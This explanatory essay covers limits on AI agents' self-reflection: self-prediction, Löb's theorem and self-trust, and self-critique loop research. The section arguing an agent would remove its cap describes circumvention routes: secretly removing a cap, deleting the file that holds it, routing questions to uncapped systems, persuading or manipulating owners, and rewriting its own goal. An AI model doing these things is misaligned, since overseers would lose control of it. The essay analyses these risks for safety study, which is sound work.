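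The result also applies to an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later moves instead of planning them. It makes these predictions from a model of its own behaviour, much as it might predict another agent's, and picks the next move that looks best given them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's self-model could represent its real strategy, but gave no example where this was true. The reflective oracle provides one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a similar device exists for agents that predict a universe they are part of.

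Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all share one oracle. They think it makes more sense for a single agent to use the same oracle for both itself and its surroundings, so the theory may suit self-prediction better than games between separate players.

### Whether language models know themselves better than others do

Kleene's theorem shows that some programs can simulate themselves, but not that language models can. Zhang and colleagues judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection". The models monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have full access to a description of how they work. A developer who can read a model's parameters and run copies of it may therefore have better information about the model than the model does.

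Some studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues find behaviour that resembles self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence well. One measure, borrowed from psychology, takes how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and divides it by how well the model does the task. This prevents a model from scoring highly just because it is good at the task.

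A high score wouldn't prove the model has inside knowledge. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 40% of hard ones, and reports those same levels of confidence. Anyone who can tell easy questions from hard ones could report the same numbers. A fair test has to compare the model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider who has seen the same questions and the same record of answers.

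An agent could try to predict its own choice by giving a copy of itself the same request, but this can be less accurate than keeping a simple record of past choices. Suppose a travel assistant randomly chooses Porto in 80% of runs and the Algarve in the rest. One trial run matches the real one with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An owner who has watched enough earlier trips and always guesses Porto is right 80% of the time. The assistant could do as well by running many copies and counting their choices, but that takes far more computation than making the decision once.

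Outsiders can sometimes also use signals from inside the model, as Ni and colleagues did with their network for early stopping.

### Which kind of unpredictability a cap changes

A hard limit on an agent's computation mainly helps observers predict it. The limit guarantees that a copy of the agent will stop, and running the copy takes no more computation than running the original. Without the limit, an observer running a copy may never find out whether the agent will reach a decision. The observer still needs the same inputs as the agent, such as tonight's room prices and the hotel's replies, and has to run several copies if the agent's choices vary. The agent can't be sure of predicting itself this way, because a full simulation could use up all the computation it is allowed for the decision.

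An agent banned from reasoning about its own future choices can't consult a prediction of its own act, so it can't set out to defy one as D does. This removes one obstacle for observers, but the agent can no longer foresee its own mistakes and warn its owner.

The ban doesn't cover predictions the agent hears from others. If Lloyd's wife had announced his order before he gave it, he might have chosen something else. To predict an agent reliably, its owner may therefore have to keep the prediction from it, or tell it only predictions that will still come true once it has heard them.

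## Whether an agent would keep a limit on its own reflection

A cap can make an agent easier to predict only while the cap stays in place. If the travel assistant can edit its own settings, or write a new assistant and hand over the bookings, its owner also has to predict whether the travel assistant will keep the cap.

An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its own design after examining it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a related notion of trust, in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it could. The two can be the same agent at different times, so an assistant that trusts its later self would not choose to change its own code. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

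Some well-known agent designs are not stable. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses the agent $10, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular decision theories, refuse. Such an agent therefore has a reason to change itself, before the toss, into one that would pay.

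Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile in isolation. Whether an agent would keep a cap on its reflection therefore depends on its other properties, including what it wants and what it can establish about its later self.

### Löb's theorem

Early work on this question considered agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the travel assistant reasons in a formal system, T, whose axioms include ordinary arithmetic, and books a room only after proving that the room is within budget. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A for the statement, inside T, that A has a proof in T. The assistant would presumably like to believe □A → A for every A, meaning that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system can't establish this in general:

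If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can prove A itself. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a sentence, ψ, that refers to itself:

1. Let ψ be equivalent to "if ψ has a proof in T, then A".
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then T proves "if ψ has a proof, then A". T also proves that ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □A.
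3. By assumption, T ⊢ □A → A. It follows that T ⊢ □ψ → A.
4. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. T can check this proof too, so T ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ A.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Suppose the assistant, M, wants to hand over to a faster version, M′, which uses the same system T and the same rule about proofs. M has read the code of M′, so for any room b it can prove

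M′ books b → □(b is within budget).

To approve M′, it needs

M′ books b → b is within budget.

The missing step is □(b is within budget) → b is within budget. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for rooms it can already prove are within budget. M would have to find all those proofs before handing over to M′, which would defeat the purpose of a successor that does its own thinking. M might still approve M′ for another reason, such as a spending limit at the bank, but not merely because T is sound (everything T proves is true).

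Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that it arises even when the second agent only looks for proofs and reports them. If M′ reports that it has proved a room is within budget, M still has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the result. M has the same trouble with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a very long proof exists, but it can't act until it has worked through the long one.

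### Three approvals and no more

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be the weakest system adequate for booking trips, and let each system above it add the assumption that the one below it is sound.

| System | Assumption it adds | Systems it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | none | none of these |
| T₁ | whatever T₀ proves is true | T₀ |
| T₂ | whatever T₁ proves is true | T₁, T₀ |
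| T₃ | whatever T₂ proves is true | T₂, T₁, T₀ |

An assistant that starts with T₃ can hand over to one with T₂, which can hand over to one with T₁, which can hand over to one with T₀. The last assistant can't approve another T₀ assistant on the grounds that it is sound, even if the only difference is a corrected spelling mistake.

Adding more levels only postpones this. With a million levels and one update an hour, the assistant would run out after about 114 years. Combining all the finite levels into one system doesn't prevent it either. The combined system can approve a successor at any finite level, but not one that uses the combined system, so the first successor has a finite number of levels and each one after it has fewer.

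A designer can therefore give an agent any finite amount of trust in its own reasoning, but each handover uses some of it up, so each assistant can approve fewer changes than the one before. This is more serious than the loss in ordinary ability, which is small. T₂ lacks T₃'s proof that T₂ is consistent, but booking a hotel is unlikely to depend on that proof.

The obstacle also works in only one direction, since an assistant with T₁ can approve a move down to T₀ but not up to T₂. If the cap limits these levels of self-trust, an agent that requires proof can't justify raising the cap. But it can't justify many harmless repairs either, which gives its designer a reason to relax that requirement.

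### Ways around the obstacle

Weaver replaces "true" with "assertible", which means having a perfect rational justification. With suitable axioms for this notion, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It still can't conclude in general that assertible statements are true, because the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would then lead to a contradiction. Weaver therefore changes the rule for acting, so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. M can then book a room based on a report from M′ without checking the proof, but it acts on a statement that it may be unable to prove.

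This works for a successor that only reports proofs. If the successor also acts, M has to approve all its future judgements at once, which Weaver considers much harder. One option is to let the successor think but not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

Another option is to leave the number of levels unspecified. Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. The first agent acts on a proof that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), the second on a proof that it is assertible κ₂ times over, and so on for later agents. A descending list of ordinary whole numbers would eventually end, as the levels below T₃ do. But any finite part of Weaver's list is consistent, so the whole list is too, and one can think of κ₁ as a very large, unnamed number. Yudkowsky and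 Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. Weaver says these also have a "nonstandard flavor" and suspects that any solution to the problem in its present form will have one.

In *Working through a small tiling result*, the agent changes what it tries to prove. A program must accept some chocolate and approve only successors that will do the same, however long the chain gets. If it tries to prove that every later program will accept the chocolate, it runs into Löb's theorem when it considers a copy of itself. The post instead calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and there is a proof that each successor it approves is good. The program approves only successors it can prove are good, so it meets this definition almost by construction and can approve its copy. The post describes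 the method as brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, rather than for a proof of goodness itself.

Another approach is to drop one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists these conditions for knowledge and belief as well as proof. The agent can form self-referential sentences, it knows what follows from the things it knows, it knows everything the logic proves, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach drops the last condition, called positive introspection. The agent then loses part of its second level of reflection, because it can't always tell what it knows, but it can know that all its knowledge is true.

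Knowledge leads to a contradiction even without positive introspection. An example is the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and then the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know it, which means that the sentence is true. But this reasoning proves the sentence, and the agent knows everything that the logic proves, so the agent does know it. Logicians call this contradiction the knower paradox. It doesn't arise for belief in Ahrenbach's logic because the logic doesn't require every belief to be true.

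An agent could also stop demanding certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong didn't prove that any agent trusts itself. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework that lets an agent hold probabilities about its own probabilities without contradiction. The agent can know its own probability to any precision short of exactness, much as D could with a reflective oracle, but no practical computer could run the framework.

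Logical induction, from a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and others, is designed for reasoners that haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. It treats probabilities as prices at which the reasoner will bet. A bookmaker with unlimited computing power could always exploit such a reasoner, so the theory requires only that the prices are not easy to exploit, taking into account how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computation it needs. According to a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, a logical inductor comes to trust its later self. If it learns that its later self will give a claim a probability of 70%, its own probability for the claim also approaches 70%. This holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", so an owner can't rely on the result by any particular date.

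### An agent with nothing to gain from changing itself

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the coin example, it pays the $10, so it does not need to change itself before the toss.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a response to every possible observation in a single decision. If outcomes depend only on its behaviour, not on how it arrives at it, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification, because a plan without modification can produce the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because, with only one decision, no earlier self has to trust a later one.

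A more realistic agent works out its response to each observation separately, but it may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent like this could gain from a modification that forces it to press green. To exclude such cases, the main theorem makes five assumptions:

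- A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a later response is worth the same as only appearing to force it and then giving that response anyway.
- If the agent leaves the later response to whatever the best combination of present and later responses requires, it expects to do at least as well as that combination.
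- The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.
- The agent is certain that it will follow the updateless rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule will select.

The proof then compares forcing a response with leaving it open. A forced response can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. Under the last three assumptions, the agent expects to do at least that well by following its ordinary rule, so it has no strict preference for self-modification.

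The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same, in which case it could modify itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) rules this out in a different model by letting the agent change itself only for a strict improvement, and proves that the agent then never changes itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines agents for which every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying.

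Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also expect that agents that learn will still need some limit on self-modification, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

The third assumption is also the one a capped agent is most likely to violate, since a cap can give it good reason to expect its later choices to fall short of the best. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if this shortfall is at most ε and the other assumptions hold, the agent can't expect to gain more than ε by modifying itself. So if a cap makes the travel assistant's later choice at most €4 worse, the assistant can expect to gain at most €4 by changing itself. The follow-up also proves that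 for certain agents that keep learning, the average shortfall shrinks to zero. A cap that prevented the assistant from learning about its mistakes could preserve the shortfall, and with it a possible motive for self-modification.

### The argument that an agent would remove its cap

The case for expecting a capable agent to remove its cap rests on three premises:

1. The cap costs the agent something that it values.
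2. The agent can see this.
3. The agent can change itself or build a successor without the cap.

An agent that wants as much as possible of what it values will remove the limit on its own reflection if doing so gets it more of what it values overall.

The first premise is false when the cap lies above the point where the agent would stop anyway. In the example with the 500-digit number, the cap at D₁ cost the agent $5 on average when the manual cost $5, but nothing when the manual cost $15. A cap can even help, since players with finite depth in the message game could sometimes attack together, which players with unlimited depth never do. However, an agent might keep that benefit after secretly removing its cap, as long as the other player still expected it to have one.

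Whether the agent can see what it loses under a cap depends on what the cap limits. A cap at D₁ forbids the agent to consider reading the manual, so it can't calculate how much it loses by not reading it. It could still notice that uncapped agents earn more. A cap on tokens hides much less, because an assistant needs few tokens to conclude that it keeps running out of time on long trips.

An agent may also know about a useful change and still not value it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who uses an agent's original code to predict whether it will pay. The agent would do better if it were the kind that refuses, and it could commit to refusing now. But under causal decision theory, it counts only the effects of committing. Committing now can't change what its original code would have done, so it doesn't commit.

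An agent that can't represent the removal of its cap has no motive to remove it, but it could still do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues describe "ignorant" predictions, in which an agent expects to keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself. Suppose such an agent needs disk space and could delete the file that contains its cap. It foresees no change in its own behaviour, so it may delete that file as readily as any other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals.

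Formal models usually assume an extreme form of the third premise. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make essentially any modification to itself at any time, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) also assumes an unlimited ability, so that its worst-case results cover weaker agents too. Real agents can do less, but even a language model that can edit only its own prompt can modify itself to some extent. Locking the code removes the most direct way around a cap, but an assistant might still pass its questions to an uncapped system or persuade its owner to raise the cap. Demski and colleagues include manipulating people among the ways an agent might get rid of a safeguard.

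Even if all three premises hold, the agent may value the cap itself. If it judges changes by its current goals, it then has a reason to keep the cap, just as another agent has a reason to remove one. That reason may be too weak to preserve the cap. If the assistant treats removing the cap as a one-time loss of €50, and the cap costs it €4 per trip, removal pays off if it expects to plan at least 13 more trips. The agent may also find a way around the cap, depending on how the value is worded. An assistant that values "I never check my own checks" can build a second assistant to check them.

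Everitt and colleagues consider making an agent dislike all self-modification, but point out that this would also rule out useful changes, such as making its program faster without altering its behaviour. Allowing only the useful changes may be hard. An agent that values the limit on its reflection too strongly could also resist an owner who wants to raise it.

An agent may still remove its cap, depending on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. An agent that scores the future by the goal it will have then can score very well by making this replacement. Such an agent could similarly stop valuing its cap and then remove it with no apparent loss.

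An agent that wants to preserve its goals might keep a cap on its reflection even if it doesn't value the cap in itself, because further reflection could lead it to revise those goals. In an invented example, removing the cap gains €4 per trip over 100 trips but brings a 1% chance of a change of goals that the agent regards as a loss of €50,000. The expected gain is €400 and the expected loss is €500, so the agent keeps the cap. The result could easily be the opposite for an agent that expects to plan more trips or is more confident that its goals will survive.

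### Checking that a change is an improvement

An agent that wants to remove its cap still has to find out whether the new version is better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates, which are programs that always finish and either accept or reject a proposed update. It proves that if an update can be any program, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

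The proof resembles the diagonal argument about D. Suppose the present agent fails at a task, and a proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own code. The replacement fails at the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the present agent or rejects one that is better.

Choosing from a list of proposals instead of judging each one doesn't solve the problem, because the list can contain a program of the same kind. A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time doesn't solve it either, because someone could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect gate without any coins. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct the bad proposal, but the proposal still exists.

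A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a false one if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues point to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. They show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. So an agent that requires proof may keep a cap that lowers its expected utility because it can't prove that removing the cap would help.

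A perfect gate is possible if it only has to judge performance within a fixed number of steps. The gate runs each of a limited number of proposals up to that step limit and picks one that scores higher than the present agent. The trick from the proof no longer works, because the gate itself takes longer than the step limit. A program that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time, so it scores zero.

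Even so, a series of updates that each pass this test can make the agent worse, without any of the programs referring to itself or trying to deceive the gate. Suppose there are ten tasks and the original agent does all of them correctly, but too slowly to finish within the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update does one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. Its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five updates of this kind, the agent does five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

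A time limit on the test can therefore influence which caps remain. If an uncapped assistant plans better trips but needs an hour for each, a gate that stops the test after ten minutes will count its successes as failures. The gate may then reject the removal of a harmful cap, or accept a tighter one. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the slow successes. It is not yet known how quickly performance can decline between these checks if the program that proposes updates adapts to their schedule.

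## How extra rounds of self-critique change a language model's answers

In a self-critique loop, the model stays the same and only its answer changes. In each round, a travel assistant might fix a plan to visit a museum on a Monday, when it is closed, or it might replace a good train connection with a bad one. The effect of capping the number of rounds depends on how often each happens.

### Where the criticism comes from

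An assistant that just rereads its plan can check it only against information it already has. If that information wrongly lists the museum as open on Mondays, the assistant will probably approve the plan again. Looking up the opening hours would give it information that the draft lacked. In programming, this new information usually comes from running the code on tests. Another model can also write the critique.

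*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how each source of feedback can fail. A model's critique of its own answer gets worse when it has the same blind spots as the answer. A test result is accurate, but the model may misread why the test failed. Critiques from several models help only if the models differ enough to notice different faults.

The loop became popular in 2023 through Self-Refine, a method by Aman Madaan and others in which one model writes, criticises and revises. In Reflexion, from the same year, an agent writes down lessons from failed attempts and uses them in later ones. Jie Huang and others then published an influential negative result. Without outside feedback, models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning, and revision could make their answers worse. Some of the earlier gains had depended on access to the correct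 answers, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

Most researchers have since turned to outside feedback. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising text or reasoning bases its critique on a signal such as a test run, a search or a formal solver. They also warn that simple comparisons can exaggerate the value of feedback, because a model that revises its answer also gets another attempt, more computation and a chance to fix its formatting.

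### A formula for accuracy after each round

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use two probabilities to describe a self-correction loop without outside feedback. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right after another round, and the critique score (CS) is the chance that the round corrects a wrong answer.

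Let Aₜ be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. It consists of the right answers that survived the last round and the wrong ones that the model fixed:

Aₜ = CL × Aₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Aₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a level, U, that another round leaves as it is. At that level U = CL × U + CS × (1 − U), which gives

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting the equation for U from the equation for Aₜ shows that each round multiplies the distance from U by CL − CS. After t rounds, therefore,

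Aₜ = U + (CL − CS)ᵗ × (A₀ − U)

Yang and colleagues found that CL − CS lies between 0 and 1 in practice, so accuracy moves closer to U with each round, whether it starts above or below U.

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers in each round and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. Then U, the accuracy it approaches over repeated rounds, is 0.10/0.15, or 66.7%, and each round leaves 85% of the gap between the model's accuracy and U.

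| Rounds | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 63.4% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The same loop lowers the better model's accuracy and raises the worse model's. In the first round, the model that starts at 80% loses 4 points by spoiling right answers and gains only 2 by fixing wrong ones. Most of its answers start out right, so even a small chance of spoiling each one has a large effect. Raising CL from 0.95 to 0.99 would lift the limit to 90.9%, while doubling CS to 0.20 would lift it only to 80%.

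### Steady accuracy with changing answers

Individual answers can still change after accuracy has reached the limit. Suppose the assistant has planned 300 trips, and 200 of the plans are good and 100 are bad. With the same probabilities as before, the next round spoils 10 good plans and repairs 10 bad ones, on average. The number of good plans stays at 200, but 20 plans, or 6.7% of the total, have switched between good and bad.

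The cap therefore determines which version of the plan each traveller receives. If an owner raises it from 40 rounds to 41, the number of good plans stays the same, but they go to a partly different set of travellers. The owner can easily predict the overall success rate, but not the result for any one trip.

These results assume that the model sees only its latest answer and that CL and CS stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues estimated both probabilities from a single round and compared the predicted accuracy with measurements over five rounds. They used eight models and eight sets of questions, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and the predictions fitted closely. When they changed the starting accuracy artificially, the final accuracy stayed the same.

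However, the models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and several small open models. The correction prompt was also very simple, since it only asked the question again. A loop that includes the model's earlier attempts or test results could behave differently.

The assumption of constant probabilities can also fail when some wrong answers are much harder to fix than others. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, can always fix 10 of those, can never fix the other 40, and never spoils a right answer. In the first round CS is 0.20, and the formula predicts that accuracy will rise steadily towards 100%. But after that round CS drops to zero, and accuracy stays at 60%. Differences between questions could also confine the switching to a few borderline cases, while most answers never change.

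### When the model can check its own work

Stav and colleagues measured how often five newer models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones without outside feedback. Each model answered, then revised its answer once, with the temperature set to zero. In one task, the model had to assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula was true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

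The table gives the fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The last column applies Yang and colleagues' formula to these results, assuming that further rounds would work like the first.

| | Before | After | Fixed | Spoiled | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, logic | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 89% |
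| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 88% |

On the logic problems, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and made very few right answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the BBEH questions. Its accuracy fell by only half a point, but 26% of its answers switched between right and wrong. It was already close to its calculated limit, so another round might well have switched just as many.

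Within BBEH, revision helped more on task types that two other models rated as easier to check (correlation 0.65). In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. The other four models scored better after revising, so the drop may be specific to this model and this game.

The study leaves out long-form writing and programming. It also tests only one revision, so it's unclear whether its rates would hold over several. It compares the revised answer with a single first answer rather than a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation that Chen and colleagues warn about.

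### Diminishing returns in code repair

A repair loop can stop once a program passes its tests, so later rounds can't spoil it. In the formula, CL is then 1 and accuracy should keep rising towards 100%, as it did when Yang and colleagues gave their models a perfect checker. In code-repair experiments, however, accuracy tends to stop improving sooner.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models over four rounds of repair on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The first round produced the largest gain for every model, from 2.4 percentage points for Qwen3 to 9.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two rounds produced most of the total gain, and three of the models gained nothing from the fourth.

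*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found a similar plateau when models guided their own repairs for up to five passes. The models fixed most of the repairable problems in the first two passes, then went back to the same places in the code and made similar changes. More reasoning before each repair didn't help, and it made most models' repairs worse, partly because the reasoning used up the token limit before the model wrote any code.

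The plateau can come later with better feedback. *Rule-Guided and Trajectory-Aware Repair for LLM-Based HLS Generation* (2026) tests a system that writes code for hardware. The loop stops when the code passes a functional test and a program can convert it into a circuit design. The first three rounds brought 70% to 83% of the total improvement, depending on the benchmark and measure, but the system still repaired a few more designs in the fifth, so a cap of two rounds would have been too low.

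Some experiments make extra rounds of self-critique look safer than they are. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked models to work out a compression program's output, or to recover the input from the output, without running any code. The models then had up to two rounds of critique and revision, and most of the gain came in the first. But the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. A travel assistant could, because it has no answer key to stop the loop.

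### Drafts that settle

Repeated revision can also reach a point where the text hardly changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured each change as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version.

With the temperature at zero, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the changes roughly followed

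Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where Δₜ is the share that changes in the step from version t to version t + 1. Apart from a floor of 0.7%, each change was therefore about 40% as large as the one before.

Wu and colleagues counted a text as settled when two consecutive revisions each changed less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. All 50 abstracts met this test at both temperatures, usually within the first few rounds. But a settled text could still change. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts went through at least one round completely unchanged, but only 28 were unchanged in the tenth round. At temperature zero, all 50 went through at least one round unchanged, but four changed again in the last round.

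To check whether the texts had improved, Wu and colleagues showed ten of the abstracts to another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It preferred the tenth version to both the original and the first revision every time, and found no change in meaning. This suggests that revising more than once helped, but it doesn't show how many rounds were needed, because Gemini didn't see the versions in between.

The setup may also have made the texts more likely to stop changing, because Wu and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and told it to leave good sentences alone. Their measure captures changes in wording, so deleting a "not" counts as a tiny change even if it reverses a claim. A text that has stopped changing can also still be wrong. For example, the travel assistant's final itinerary could include a museum that is closed.

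### Rules for stopping a loop

If revisions shrink in this way, a loop could stop when the drafts become similar enough instead of after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared the two approaches. One copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions using several supplied passages, and another copy criticised the answers. Software turned each draft into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. The early-stopping loop ended when the distance between consecutive drafts was below 0.06 twice in a row.

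An earlier version of the project claimed that a loop of self-critique was certain to settle. It treated each round as a contraction, a step that brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem would then guarantee that the loop approaches the same final draft, whatever the first one was. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that a language model's revisions work this way, and because the same request can produce different text each time.

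In the experiment, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of the loops. Shrivastava proves that the loop always stops, but the proof relies entirely on a fixed maximum number of rounds. A rule that stops the loop based on content may still save work.

On 60 test questions, the rules performed as follows. Another run of the same small model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

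| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | 6.0 | same | 0.670 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |

The content-based rule used far fewer tokens than six rounds, at about the same quality. A simple cap of three rounds used even fewer, and the first draft scored highest, although its lead over six rounds could be due to chance. The rule that waited for the critic's approval never ended a loop early, and the rule that asked a judge to score every draft more than doubled the number of tokens.

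These questions had short answers, which revision can do little to improve. On other tasks, a flexible rule can do better. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) weighs the improvement from another round against the resources it uses, much as the value of computation does. Three models improved less with each round, while their total use of resources kept rising at about the same rate. Under these conditions, the best policy uses the same threshold in every round, and it consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds.

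A loop also doesn't have to return its last draft. If Shrivastava's loop had returned the highest-scoring draft for each question, the average score would have been 0.785. Part of that gain may be noise, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours drafts that scored well by chance. None of the practical rules came close to 0.785, so finding the best round was much harder than saving tokens.

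*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) likewise treats deciding when to stop and choosing which version to return as linked problems. A loose cap on rounds is less risky if the system saves every draft and can recognise the best one, because it can return an earlier draft when the final round makes the answer worse. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested a simpler safeguard with two small Qwen3 models, replacing an answer only if the new one scored higher. After one round, both models did better with this rule than when they always replaced the answer. Without the rule, the larger model's performance peaked after two rounds and fell slightly in the third.

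The safeguard depends on the score being informative. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) considers checkers that sometimes reject valid plans, which can lead the model to damage a plan that needed no repair. Its method compares how often the checker accepts valid and invalid plans. If it can't establish whether the checker accepts valid plans more often, it falls back on a cautious rule for keeping the best plan so far.

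The model can also decide when to stop. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that ended when the model found nothing to correct and replied "CONFIRMED". On 82% to 88% of questions, this happened before the loop reached its cap. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on competition mathematics, where only 26% of first answers were right, and by 4.2 points on simpler arithmetic. It showed no clear gain on a set of 100 reasoning questions.

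Yu and colleagues also tried stopping the self-critique loop when the model's stated confidence was high enough. Thresholds from 60% to 90% all ended the loop after the first answer because the model was overconfident. Asking it to look for a specific correction worked better than asking how sure it was.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and decide when to stop. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft or declared that it was finished. The copy used the same model, so only the instructions changed.

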